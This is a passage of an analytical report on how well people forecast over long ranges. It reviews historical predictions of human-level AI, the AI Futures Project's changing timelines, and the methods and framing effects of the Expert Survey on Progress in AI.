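PredictionBook's long-range questions seem to have been of this kind. If its users had been perfectly calibrated, the probabilities they gave would have produced average scores of about 0.138 for ranges under a year and 0.118 for ranges over five years. Their actual scores were worse by 0.024 and 0.022. Nearly all of the apparent improvement at longer range therefore came from forecasts closer to 0% or 100% rather than from better calibration.

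Comparing forecasts on the same question avoids this problem, and niplav found that people generally did better on a question as its answer approached. Some of that improvement comes from the questions themselves. Whether something will happen by December gets easier to forecast during the autumn because there is less time left for it to happen.

We can't tell from the data how far ahead forecasts stop being useful. In niplav's estimates, forecasts become no better than chance anywhere from less than a day to about 10²¹ years ahead, depending on whether the comparison is within or across questions and on the curve fitted to it.

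On both websites, people overestimated how often the events they were asked about would happen, and the overestimate seemed to grow with range. We would expect the opposite if people mainly forgot how much can happen in a long time. They may start with too high a probability for any event they are asked about. In that case, correctly compounding their answer for a near date would make their answer for a far date worse.

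### From months of politics to decades of technology

Superforecasters kept their advantage at the longest ranges in the IARPA tournament. Tetlock told a later session of the seminar, published by Edge (2015), that they forecast about as accurately 400 days ahead as ordinary forecasters did 80 days ahead. In an unpublished project report cited by Open Philanthropy, ordinary forecasters did no better than chance, by one measure, about 375 days before a question closed. Superforecasters did much better than chance at that distance, and about as well as they did at 125 days. Muehlhauser considers this compatible with accuracy declining slowly over longer ranges, but the tournament has no data to confirm it. Questions open for a year may also have differed from those open for a month.

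A forecast's subject probably matters as much as its range. The political scientist Daniel Treisman, whose comments Tetlock and colleagues discuss in their reply, suggests that long-range forecasting works where causes are regular. A country needs particular materials, skills and motives to build a nuclear bomb, and specialists can check for them, whereas borders change for many unrelated reasons. By that reasoning, a technology whose remaining steps are known should be easier to forecast than one that depends on a discovery nobody can describe yet. The nuclear specialists' success may therefore not carry over to technology in general.

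People's neglect of dates may carry over to AI predictions more easily than forecasting accuracy does. Nothing in the Assad experiment suggests that people pay more attention to dates when the subject is a machine instead of a regime, and comparing five years with 25 leaves more room for error than comparing three months with six. However, surveys often ask the same person about both dates, which draws attention to the difference and is likely to make the neglect milder than in the Assad experiment. The nuclear and border forecasters saw all their dates together, with a reminder that the probabilities were cumulative, and their answers rose clearly for later dates.

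No one yet knows whether people who forecast well over months also forecast well over decades. The Forecasting Research Institute designed a tournament partly to find out. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, it collected forecasts that will let researchers compare each person's accuracy for 2024 with their accuracy for 2030 and 2050.

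## Whether human-level AI has always been predicted for about twenty years ahead

Forecasts of human-level AI go back to 1950, so many of the early predicted dates have passed. A common complaint is that forecasters always put human-level AI about twenty years away.

The best-known example is from Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, who wrote in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965) that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years, or by 1985. The mathematician Alan Turing allowed more time. In 1950 he predicted that computers would pass for human 30% of the time by 2000, a forecast that opens Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012).

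In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie asked more than sixty computer scientists when a computing system would show intelligence at an adult human level. *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), a catalogue of such polls by the research group AI Impacts, reports that fewer than a third expected it by 1992, almost another third chose 2022, and the rest chose later dates. More than two-thirds therefore thought Simon's twenty years too short. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* adds that Michie seems to have offered no options between twenty and fifty years, so some who chose fifty, the median answer, may have expected thirty. By Mullins's 30% rule, a fifty-year forecast from 1972 would still succeed if such a machine arrived by 2037.

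A 2016 Open Philanthropy history of AI forecasts dates the peak of the hype to 1956–1973 and finds that people commonly exaggerate that hype. After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, partly because earlier optimistic predictions had failed. Excitement in the early 1980s was mostly about "expert systems", programs with narrow commercial uses. So for long periods, most experts did not predict human-level AI in twenty years or give any date.

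### One year from each forecaster

Armstrong and Sotala used a larger collection, which Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had compiled from the literature on behalf of the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It contained 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 indicated when human-level AI would arrive.

Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. He used the midpoint of a range, the year a forecaster gave with a 50% chance, or the median answer of a poll. A few forecasters had given dates only for AI weaker or much stronger than human level, and he used those dates unchanged. Many statements needed interpretation. For example, "within thirty years" could mean a deadline thirty years away or a range with its midpoint fifteen years away.

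Of the 95 dates, 34 were 16 to 25 years after the prediction. That is a noticeable cluster for a ten-year band, but nearly two-thirds of the predictions fell outside it. Gaps of fifty years between forecasts were common, and seven dates were later than 2100. One explanation Armstrong and Sotala discuss is that a date about twenty years away makes a researcher's work seem relevant but can't be proved wrong during their current career. Round numbers may also contribute, since "twenty years" and "twenty-five years" both fall inside the band.

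Fifteen of the forecasts had failed by 2012, and the times between when they were made and the dates they gave looked much like those in the whole collection. Armstrong and Sotala took this as a warning that newer forecasts might share the old errors. But AI Impacts is right that comparing failed predictions with all predictions doesn't compare old ones with new ones. Only forecasts with fairly short ranges could have failed by 2012, and a prediction made in 1970 for 2050 could not yet have failed.

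Fifteen failures are also too few to reveal much about calibration, especially since most of the forecasters gave no probabilities. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) conclude that the field still lacks the resolved forecasts needed to check calibration.

### The misread column

Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts and non-experts gave similar dates, with 21 of 62 experts and 13 of 33 non-experts predicting human-level AI in 16–25 years. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) traced this finding to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed.

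The published spreadsheet had no column for expertise. The column used to separate experts from non-experts recorded how each forecaster arrived at a date. "Expert authority" seems to have meant either an expert's unexplained intuition or a non-expert's reliance on experts, so an expert who used a model counted as a non-expert. Five people, including Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, appeared in both groups.

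Armstrong then redid the comparison using AI Impacts' classification of the forecasters, which separates researchers working directly on artificial general intelligence (AGI) from other AI researchers.

| Group | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

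The groups are tiny, and the 54% is only seven of 13 AGI researchers. Still, it seems to be mainly AGI researchers and futurists who predict AI in about twenty years. Among other AI researchers, almost as many put it more than 75 years away as 10 to 25 years away.

### Predicting AI for one's own lifetime

Another explanation for the dates is the Maes–Garreau law, the claim that people predict that AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired*, named it in 2007 after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau.

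Armstrong and Sotala could estimate when the forecaster would die for 55 of the predictions, and only 12 of those (22%) gave a date within five years of the expected death. This is evidence against the strict form of the law, which puts the predicted date close to the forecaster's death. It is still consistent with a looser form, that people choose dates they expect to live to see. For example, a forty-year-old who predicts AI in twenty years can expect to live to see it, but the date is well before their expected death.

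Under either form of the law, older forecasters should predict shorter waits. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a re-examination of the same collection, found almost no correlation between age and predicted wait (−0.017). The data therefore don't support the law, though a few extreme dates could be obscuring a modest relationship. Those dates pull the collection's average predicted date to 2067, compared with a median of 2037.

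### Who publishes a date

AI Impacts cut the collection from 95 entries to 65. It removed duplicates, poll results, predictions that weren't about general AI, and repeat predictions by the same person within ten years, and it added a few missing predictions. It also replaced Armstrong's midpoint rule, which could put "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" fifty years apart, although the speakers probably meant nearly the same thing. AI Impacts recorded the earliest year by which a statement implied that AI was more likely than not.

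By this measure, the median prediction was thirty years ahead rather than twenty, but the measure can overstate how far away forecasters expected AI to be. For example, someone who expects AI by 2030 but says only that it will exist by 2060 is counted as predicting 2060.

The distance between the date of a prediction and the date predicted for human-level AI stayed roughly constant. It had only a weak correlation (0.13) with the date of the prediction, whereas it would have shrunk by a year every year if everyone had been predicting the same year. Forecasts from before and after 2000 had similar distances. The exceptions were six forecasts from before 1980, all shorter than the thirty-year median, which would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time. AI Impacts cautions that most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another, which leaves little time for the distance to change.

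The forecasts in the collection come mostly from different people, so they can't show that individuals kept postponing their dates. Kurzweil has kept his prediction of 2029 for a computer that passes the Turing test. The predicted distance to AI can stay constant without anyone changing a date if people who expect AI fairly soon are more likely to publish a forecast. Someone who thinks AI is eighty years away has little reason to write about it. The forecasts published in each decade would then come mostly from people who expected AI within the next few decades, whatever their colleagues thought.

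AI Impacts looked for such selection by comparing public statements with surveys of similar people. AI researchers interviewed in 2011–2012 gave a median date of 2062, while those who made public statements gave a median of 2051. In a 2005 survey of contributors to reports on emerging technologies, the median was 2085, compared with 2062 for similar public statements. About half of the comparisons showed no clear difference, and AI Impacts estimates the overall gap at around a decade. The surveys also have selection problems, because several recruited at AGI conferences, which attract people who think AGI is achievable.

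### When a receding date is reasonable

A single interview can reveal flat answers, but someone has to ask again years later to find out whether the predicted date stays the same number of years away. Even if it does, the answers may have been well spread out each time.

In 2012–13, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom polled four groups on when machines would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human, and the answers varied widely.

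| Group | Answers | Response rate | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI conference participants | 72 | 65% | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Participants at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 49% | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Leading AI researchers | 29 | 29% | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 | 10% | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |

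In each group, the 90% year was about twice as far away as the 50% year, much as in the RAND panels of 1964. The 50% years were 27 to 37 years away, again more than twenty. Expert dates have not moved steadily later since then. Sarma and colleagues report a median of 2047 from the 2023 survey of AI researchers, 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. That is within the 2040–2050 range that Müller and Bostrom's groups gave a decade earlier, although the 2023 survey defined the milestone more strictly.

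Whether a predicted date should move later as time passes depends partly on what the forecaster thinks AI still needs. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish "grind", meaning hard work and money, from "insight", meaning ideas nobody has had yet. If someone expects human-level AI once computers reach a certain speed, and computers speed up on schedule, the date should not change, and a forecaster who postpones it has abandoned the original argument. But if AI needs an unknown insight, the chance of finding it in any given year may stay roughly constant, and so may the expected wait.

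Long failure can even justify a date that recedes faster than time passes. Suppose a forecaster knows only that people have tried for *n* years without success, and started out thinking every possible yearly chance of success equally likely. Laplace's rule of succession then gives

P(success within *m* more years) = *m* / (*n* + *m* + 1)

This probability reaches 50% when *m* is *n* + 1, so the wait for even odds is about as long as the time already spent. Counting from 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field, the even-odds date was 17 years away in 1972 and 57 years away in 2012. The rule is crude because it ignores partial progress. But a forecaster who said "twenty years" in both 1972 and 2012 was more optimistic than the rule by the second date, and needed evidence of progress to justify the difference.

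Armstrong and Sotala use a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture from 1859, as an example of an insight whose timing is hard to predict. They took the conjecture's age as a hint that a solution was not close. By Laplace's rule, after 153 years without a proof, the chance of one in the fourteen years after 2012 was about 8%.

"Twenty years" looks like a default number when a forecaster repeats it after good and bad years alike, or can't say what has to happen in the meantime. Repeating it is also suspect if the forecaster was nearly certain each time. Suppose someone gave a 90% chance of human-level AI within twenty years in 1965, 1985 and 2005. If those probabilities were right, the chance of all three forecasts failing was one in a thousand. At 50%, it would have been one in eight.

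### From 2027 to 2030 and back

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, has kept unusually full records of its members' changing dates. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) described a scenario in which AI overtakes human experts during 2027. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the years by which Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland gave AGI a 50% chance, going back to 2018 and 2021 respectively. AGI here means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The table shows in brackets how many years ahead each predicted date was, and its April 2026 row applies the change of about a year and a half that the group announced that month.

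| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 (52) | – |
| 2021 | 2029 (8) | 2060 (39) |
| 2022 | 2027 (5) | 2050 (28) |
| January 2024 | 2027 (3) | 2038 (14) |
| April 2025 | 2028 (3) | 2031 (6) |
| November 2025 | 2030 (5) | 2035 (10) |
| January 2026 | December 2030 (5) | January 2035 (9) |
| April 2026 | Mid-2029 (3) | Mid-2033 (7) |

The 2018 figure is a reconstruction, because the only forecast Kokotajlo had given was a 30% chance by 2040. From late 2022 to January 2025, Kokotajlo's date stayed at 2027, so the time left until it shrank. Over the next twelve months, Kokotajlo pushed the date back by more than three years, so the time left grew. Lifland brought the date forward by almost thirty years between 2021 and April 2025, then pushed it back by about four.

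Press coverage made the 2025 delay look larger than it was. The scenario's 2027 date was its authors' single most likely year, and their medians were later. According to the AI Futures Project, several newspapers compared 2027 with the new medians. Kokotajlo's own median had moved from 2028 to December 2030.

The group usually gave reasons for changing its forecasts, which a forecaster repeating a default number could not do. Lifland moved his forecast to 2033 in July 2025, after the group corrected its model. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) checked the group's scenario against events and found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. The group later raised this estimate to about 75%. However, Lifland admits forgetting the exact reasons for two changes in 2024.

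The predicted dates moved earlier again in April 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) relied mainly on the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI model completes at a given success rate. The update shortened the estimate of its doubling time from five and a half months to between four and four and a half. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought necessary for automating a company's programming from three years to one, because a new Anthropic model had impressed him.

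By August the dates had moved slightly earlier again. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) forecast when a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. They assumed that AI would advance as fast as is technically feasible. Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance by November 2027 and a 90% chance by April 2030. Lifland gave a 50% chance by January 2030 and a 90% chance by October 2070.

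Lifland's answers show how a slowly rising probability can push a forecast date further away as time passes. Suppose the milestone has not arrived by January 2030, and that for each of the next forty years Lifland gives it the same chance of arriving if it hasn't already. The August answers then imply a new even-odds date of about 2047. The wait until even odds would have grown from three and a half years to more than seventeen, even though Lifland had learned only that the milestone had not arrived by 2030.

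The forecast dates then moved earlier. In November METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI's own contribution. In the most aggressive of the group's August forecasts, the chance of an AI-driven speed-up that large by then was less than 4%. Lifland and colleagues now expect AI able to replace a company's human researchers in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give chances of 35% to 65% that AI able to automate all white-collar work, a milestone close to the AGI in the table, will arrive before 2028.

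Kokotajlo's date for AGI was therefore about five years away in late 2022. Four years later, on the November figures, it was roughly one or two years away. A critic who checked only in January 2024, April 2025 and January 2026 would have found it three, three and five years away, and might have concluded that it would keep moving further away.

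## The surveys of AI researchers from 2016 to 2024

Kokotajlo and Lifland give odds for several dates, but they are only two people. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI asks hundreds or thousands of AI researchers for three points each on a forecast, enough to compare each person's near and far answers. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Katja Grace has led it four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024.

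The survey goes to people who have recently published at leading AI conferences. In October 2023, 2,778 of them responded, 15% of those contacted. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), looked for signs that people with unusual opinions were more likely to respond and found none that would change the results much. But only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when machines would become smarter than people. Many of the rest probably worked out their answers about distant dates while taking the survey.

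The survey defines human-level AI in two ways. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor (FAOL) means that machines could be built to do the work of every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions depend on what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it.

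| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI by | 50% chance of FAOL by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The date for a 50% chance of HLMI moved by one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then moved 13 years earlier in the fourteen months before the 2023 survey, during which ChatGPT was launched. The date for a 10% chance moved only from 2029 to 2027. But measured from each survey, the wait for a 10% chance fell from seven years to four, and the wait for a 50% chance fell from 37 years to 24. Both waits shrank by roughly two-fifths, so the researchers seem to have shortened their whole timeline, not just the distant part.

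### Three answers and a curve

Half the respondents get fixed-years questions and estimate the probability of arrival by each of three dates. The other half get fixed-probabilities questions and estimate how many years it will take for the chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The fixed dates are 10, 20 and 50 years away, except that the last date for HLMI is 40 years away. That was a mistake in the 2016 survey, and the later surveys kept it so that the results would be comparable.

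Either way, each person gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fit a gamma distribution to each person's pairs, producing a curve that starts at zero on the day of the survey and rises towards 100%. They then average everyone's probabilities for each future year. The headline date is the year in which this average reaches 50%.

A gamma curve has only two parameters, shape and scale, so it usually can't pass through all three points. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found that the fitting method often matched two points exactly and ignored the third. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. The fitting rule causes this by giving an error of five percentage points the same weight at 50% as at 99%, although near 99% such an error can turn a small doubt into almost none.

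Adamczewski informally estimated that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor. But replacing the gamma curves with flexible ones that pass through all three points hardly changed the result for the group, perhaps because most of the original fits were acceptable.

### Average or median

The method of combining the curves matters much more. Adamczewski prefers to take the median probability across the curves for each year, and also pools the answers about HLMI and FAOL.

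| Results for 2023 | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, gamma curves, average | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, gamma curves, average | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL pooled, flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(Adamczewski's recalculation puts the 50% date for FAOL at 2110, where Grace and colleagues report 2116.)

The year 2843 is so late because of the sceptics. If a fifth of a group thinks that something will never happen, the group's average can't pass 80%, however sure everyone else is. For near dates, a few optimists raise the average. If a tenth of the respondents had been certain of HLMI by 2027 and everyone else had ruled it out, the average would have been 10%, the figure the survey reported for that year. The real answers were less extreme, but the median for the near years was well below the average.

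Respondents disagreed especially sharply about FAOL. For 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one large cluster of probabilities near zero and another near 100%, like the split group at the beginning of this report, so an average of about 50% described the views of few respondents.

Averaging the years instead of the probabilities doesn't work. In 2023 Grace and colleagues counted "never" as 100 million years, so one such answer in a hundred adds a million years to the average. The average wait for a 90% chance of FAOL was about a million years, while the median was 100 years.

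Adamczewski has very low confidence that the median is better than the average, and chose it mainly because taking the median of the probabilities gives the same curve as taking the median of the years. The date for a 50% chance of HLMI is fairly stable under other methods. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) took the medians of the two numbers that define each gamma curve, and got 2058 from the 2016 survey instead of 2061. But their method made the group's curve steeper. The choice of method therefore affects the two ends of a timeline more than the middle, which makes near and far answers harder to compare.

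The range of opinion may be more informative than any combined date. The middle half of the researchers' probabilities for the automation of all tasks or occupations by 2048 ran from 1% to 60%. The researchers don't seem to realise how much they disagree. In an earlier version of the 2023 results, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report that 44% thought their view of when HLMI would arrive differed "not much" from the typical AI researcher's, and only 10% thought it differed "a lot".

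### What happens to a compressed answer

Suppose someone gives HLMI a 30% chance within 10 years, 35% within 20 and 40% within 40. Finding this person's 50% date requires extending a curve beyond the last answer. A convenient one is the Weibull curve, which allows the hazard to rise or fall over time:

P(*t* years) = 1 − exp(−(*t*/*λ*)ᵏ)

The hazard is constant if *k* is 1 and falls over time if *k* is below 1. The best fit has *k* at about 0.26 and *λ* at about 530 years. It matches all three answers to within 0.2 percentage points and reaches 50% after roughly 130 years. A constant hazard based on the first answer alone would reach 50% after 19 years.

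A gamma curve fitted to the same answers reaches 50% a little before 120 years, so the choice of curve makes little difference to that date. But the gamma curve reaches 90% after roughly 3,000 years and the Weibull curve after about 13,000, and neither number is evidence of what the person thinks. A third curve, which levels off at 45%, would fit the answers about as well and never reach 50%.

Zhang and colleagues point out that a gamma curve assumes the technology will arrive eventually. A respondent who thinks AI will probably come soon or not at all may therefore appear in the results as expecting it in the next century. The same happens to a respondent who never adjusted their first answer for the longer periods.

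Such people would affect a group's far dates much more than its 50% date. If the answers of three-quarters of a group follow a constant hazard that reaches 50% after 20 years, and the other quarter answer 30%, 35% and 40%, the averaged curve reaches 50% after 23 years instead of 20. It reaches 80% after 72 years instead of 46.

Bunched answers to a fixed-probabilities question instead produce a very narrow curve. If someone replies 8, 10 and 12 years, the curve gives almost no chance of arrival within five years and more than 99% within fifteen. Yet this person and the one who gave three similar probabilities may both have settled on one number and moved too little from it.

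### Two wordings, two timelines

Fixed-probabilities questions consistently produce earlier dates. In 2023, the combined forecast for a 50% chance of HLMI was 17 years away among people who got fixed-probabilities questions and 34 years away among those who got fixed-years questions. AI Impacts assigned the wordings at random, so the difference must come from the questions rather than the people answering them.

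Zhang and colleagues found a similar effect in a separate survey in 2019. They used a looser definition of human-level AI, under which machines collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Their main analysis covered 289 researchers, whose combined forecast gave a 50% chance of reaching it by 2060. After adjusting for demographic differences, the fixed-probabilities wording made timelines 57% shorter, so someone who would have said 40 years under the other wording would have said about 17.

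Adamczewski's medians of the raw answers, before any curve fitting, show where the two groups part in 2023.

| Fixed-years question on HLMI | Median answer | Fixed-probabilities question on HLMI | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | Years until a 10% chance | 5 |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | Years until a 50% chance | 20 |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | Years until a 90% chance | 50 |

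Respondents may have adjusted too little from their first answer, which could explain part of the gap. In the group that gave probabilities, this would keep the later probabilities too low and delay the 50% date. In the group that gave years, it would make the later years too early and bring the 50% date forward. But the groups already differ in their first answers, before any adjustment. The group that gave probabilities reaches a 10% chance after ten years, and the group that gave years reaches it after five.

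The fixed-probabilities question may also suggest that the technology is coming, because respondents must say when the chance will reach 90%, not whether it ever will. Someone who doubts it has to write "never" or a huge number, but can answer a fixed-years question with a low percentage. No one knows which wording gives better forecasts, and Grace and colleagues give them equal weight.

For FAOL, the fixed-years half of the data provides little evidence about the headline date of 2116. The last date those respondents considered was 2073, 50 years away, and their median answer for it was 10%. Their apparent views about 2116 come entirely from the fitted curves.

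### Whether the researchers neglected the time frame

The constant-hazard yardstick can be applied to the median answers in surveys that ask for three dates. If everyone expected a constant hazard, the median far answer would equal the yardstick's value for the median near answer. Disagreement among respondents can't make medians look flat, as it can with averages. The table uses the 2023 fixed-years answers about HLMI and FAOL, and the answers to two questions about what would follow HLMI.

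| Question | Near answer | Far answer | Far answer at a constant hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 10 and 20 years | 10% | 30% | 19% |
| HLMI, 10 and 40 years | 10% | 50% | 34% |
| FAOL, 20 and 50 years | 2% | 10% | 5% |
| Much faster technological progress, 2 and 30 years after HLMI | 20% | 80% | 96% |
| AI vastly better than humans at all professions, 2 and 30 years after HLMI | 10% | 60% | 79% |

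On both questions about human-level AI, the answers for far dates are higher than a constant hazard would give. The typical researcher seems to think that AI still lacks something that will probably arrive later. The average answers for HLMI support the same conclusion. They were 18%, 35% and 55% for the three dates, almost exactly what a constant hazard would give a single person who started at 18%. But the researchers disagreed widely, and with constant hazards, disagreement lowers the average for later dates. If five equal groups had said 0%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 55% for the first ten years, which roughly matches the real spread, constant hazards would have produced an average of only 42% after forty years, compared with the actual 55%.

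For events after HLMI, respondents gave lower thirty-year probabilities than a constant hazard would imply from their two-year answers. A falling hazard makes sense, because if AI that outperforms everyone has not sped up technology within a few years, something must be holding it back. Respondents may also have adjusted their answers too little between two years and thirty. The medians aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

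They also can't show how many individuals gave compressed answers about HLMI, but the averages set a rough limit. The average probability rose by 36 points between ten and forty years. If a third of the respondents had raised their answers by only ten points, as in the example above, the other two-thirds must have raised theirs by almost 50 on average. So compressed answers may have been fairly common, but they can't have been the norm.

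Flat answers of 0% were common. At least 15% of the people who got the fixed-years question on FAOL gave it no chance even within 50 years, so they must also have given 0% for the two earlier dates, unless their answers fell over time. Three answers of 0% fit a constant hazard of zero. People who gave them were certain that no machine will be able to do every job by 2073, which is a very strong claim but not time-frame neglect.

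Some respondents misunderstood the dates. Grace and colleagues threw out answers from 206 of 2,752 people because their probabilities fell as the period got longer, which is impossible for a cumulative probability. If all 206 were asked the fixed-years questions, as seems likely, they made up about 15% of that half of the sample. Many may have given a separate probability for each period instead of a running total.

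The researchers also excluded answers that added up to exactly 100%, but only from people who had given falling probabilities elsewhere. Someone who meant 30% for the first ten years, 35% for the next ten and 35% for the twenty after that was certain that AI would arrive within forty years. If that person's other answers happened to rise, these figures would stay in the data and be read as cumulative probabilities, and the fitted curve would wrongly suggest that the person doubted AI would come this century. Besides "soon", "little change" and "no thought about the later date", a compressed answer can therefore mean that the person may have given a probability for each period instead of the total by each date.

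### Every task by 2047, every job by 2116

The wording of the milestone affects the answers even more than whether the question asks for a year or a probability. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every occupation too. Yet in all three published sets of results from 2016 to 2023, the 50% date for full automation of labor (FAOL) is more than sixty years later than the date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls the 2023 results "full of contradictions".

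Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Before the FAOL question, respondents gave dates for automating the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about the hardest case first may have led them to give later dates for FAOL. In the earlier version of the paper, Grace and colleagues add that some people may have thought of physical work only when asked about occupations, or may have answered about adoption despite the instructions. Respondents most often named computer and mathematical occupations as among the last to be automated, with 91 answers, ahead of science, healthcare and management.

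In a third method, researchers estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they entered it. Extending that pace without acceleration put human-level performance 19 years away for the median respondent. This is much closer to the 24 years that the direct questions gave for HLMI than to the 93 years they gave for FAOL.

People who quote a date from the survey usually give only the earlier one, for HLMI. Adamczewski checked 20 works that cited the 2023 results and found seven that gave a date for either milestone. Six gave only the HLMI date, one gave both, and none gave only the FAOL date. A claim that AI researchers expect human-level AI by the middle of the century therefore reflects their answers to only one of two nearly equivalent questions.

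Some of the FAOL answers have also moved closer together over the years. For the 2016 survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported median waits of 50, 100 and 200 years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of FAOL. These figures look more like round numbers than the results of calculations. In 2023 the medians for the same fixed-probabilities question were 40, 70 and 100 years, so the wait for a 90% chance had halved while the wait for a 10% chance had fallen by only a fifth.

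### Dates for narrower milestones

Most of these dates are too far away to check, but the survey also covers narrower tasks, 39 of them in 2023. A task counts as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could get AI to do it within a year if it chose to. Respondents gave all but six of the tasks at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years. They expected that by 2028 AI would be able to build a payment-processing website from scratch, fine-tune a language model by itself and imitate a hit artist's new song.

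Of the 18 tasks that the 2016 survey also covered, 15 had later dates in the newer surveys and three had earlier ones, while the date for human-level AI (HLMI) moved earlier. The later task dates resemble the slipping dates in Japan's surveys, but they may be partly due to AI Impacts keeping every task from 2016 on the list, whether or not AI could already do it. Nearly a year after ChatGPT launched, the 2023 list still included transcribing speech, writing a good high-school history essay and writing simple Python code from a description.

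Each fitted curve starts on the day of the survey, so a task can't receive a date in the past. A milestone that AI reached years ago will get a later date in each new survey as long as some respondents don't know about it or read its description strictly. Later dates for such tasks are not evidence of slow progress.

Forecast dates for individual milestones can also move a long way in a few years. Researchers surveyed in 2016 gave a 50% chance that AI would write a *New York Times* bestseller by 2059. In Zhang and colleagues' 2019 survey, that date was 2034, and they suggest that new language models may have been the reason. They also resurveyed people who had answered in 2016. Among the 49 whose answers on human-level machine intelligence (HLMI) could be matched, the 50% date moved later, from 2062 to 2076, though this could be chance in so small a group.

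### The Millennium problem

The tasks with the latest dates in 2023 were mathematical. Respondents gave AI an even chance of proving theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals within 22 years, and of solving a long-standing open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years, or by around 2050. The second date is three years later than their date for machines that do every task better than people.

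AI Impacts ran the next survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. The researchers' forecasts for AI in mathematics were no earlier than before. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that their median date for AI solving an open problem of this kind was about 2054.

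The month the survey came out, OpenAI published a solution to one of the Millennium Problems, Navier–Stokes, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down, or "blow up". Mathematicians had been getting closer for some time. Quanta Magazine describes evidence from 2013 that a simpler set of equations could blow up inside a spinning cylinder, and later results that made many suspect the same of Navier–Stokes. Metz reported in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours* that the solution took 10,000 AI agents 88 hours.

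An early arrival doesn't by itself prove a median of 2054 wrong, because that depends on how much probability the researchers gave to the first 21 months. A constant hazard with even odds of arrival by 2054 would give about 4% for that period. The same calculation for the 2023 survey gives about 7% for the three years that followed. With dozens of tasks on the list, one or two arrivals that each had a 4% chance would not be strange.

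Todd reports that by October AI had also solved hundreds more important open problems. Progress on so many problems at once makes it more likely that the researchers misjudged how fast AI was improving at mathematics than that they made one sound estimate and were unlucky.

They may also have thought about a typical open problem, when the question was about the first one to be solved. Six Millennium problems were still unsolved in 2024. Suppose AI had even odds of solving any given one of them within a hundred years, with a chance that stayed constant over time and was independent of the other problems. The first solution would then have even odds of coming within about 17 years. Someone who answers for one famous problem will therefore give much too late a date, even if they judge its difficulty sensibly. This error resembles time-frame neglect, except that the person overlooks the number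 of problems instead of the length of time.

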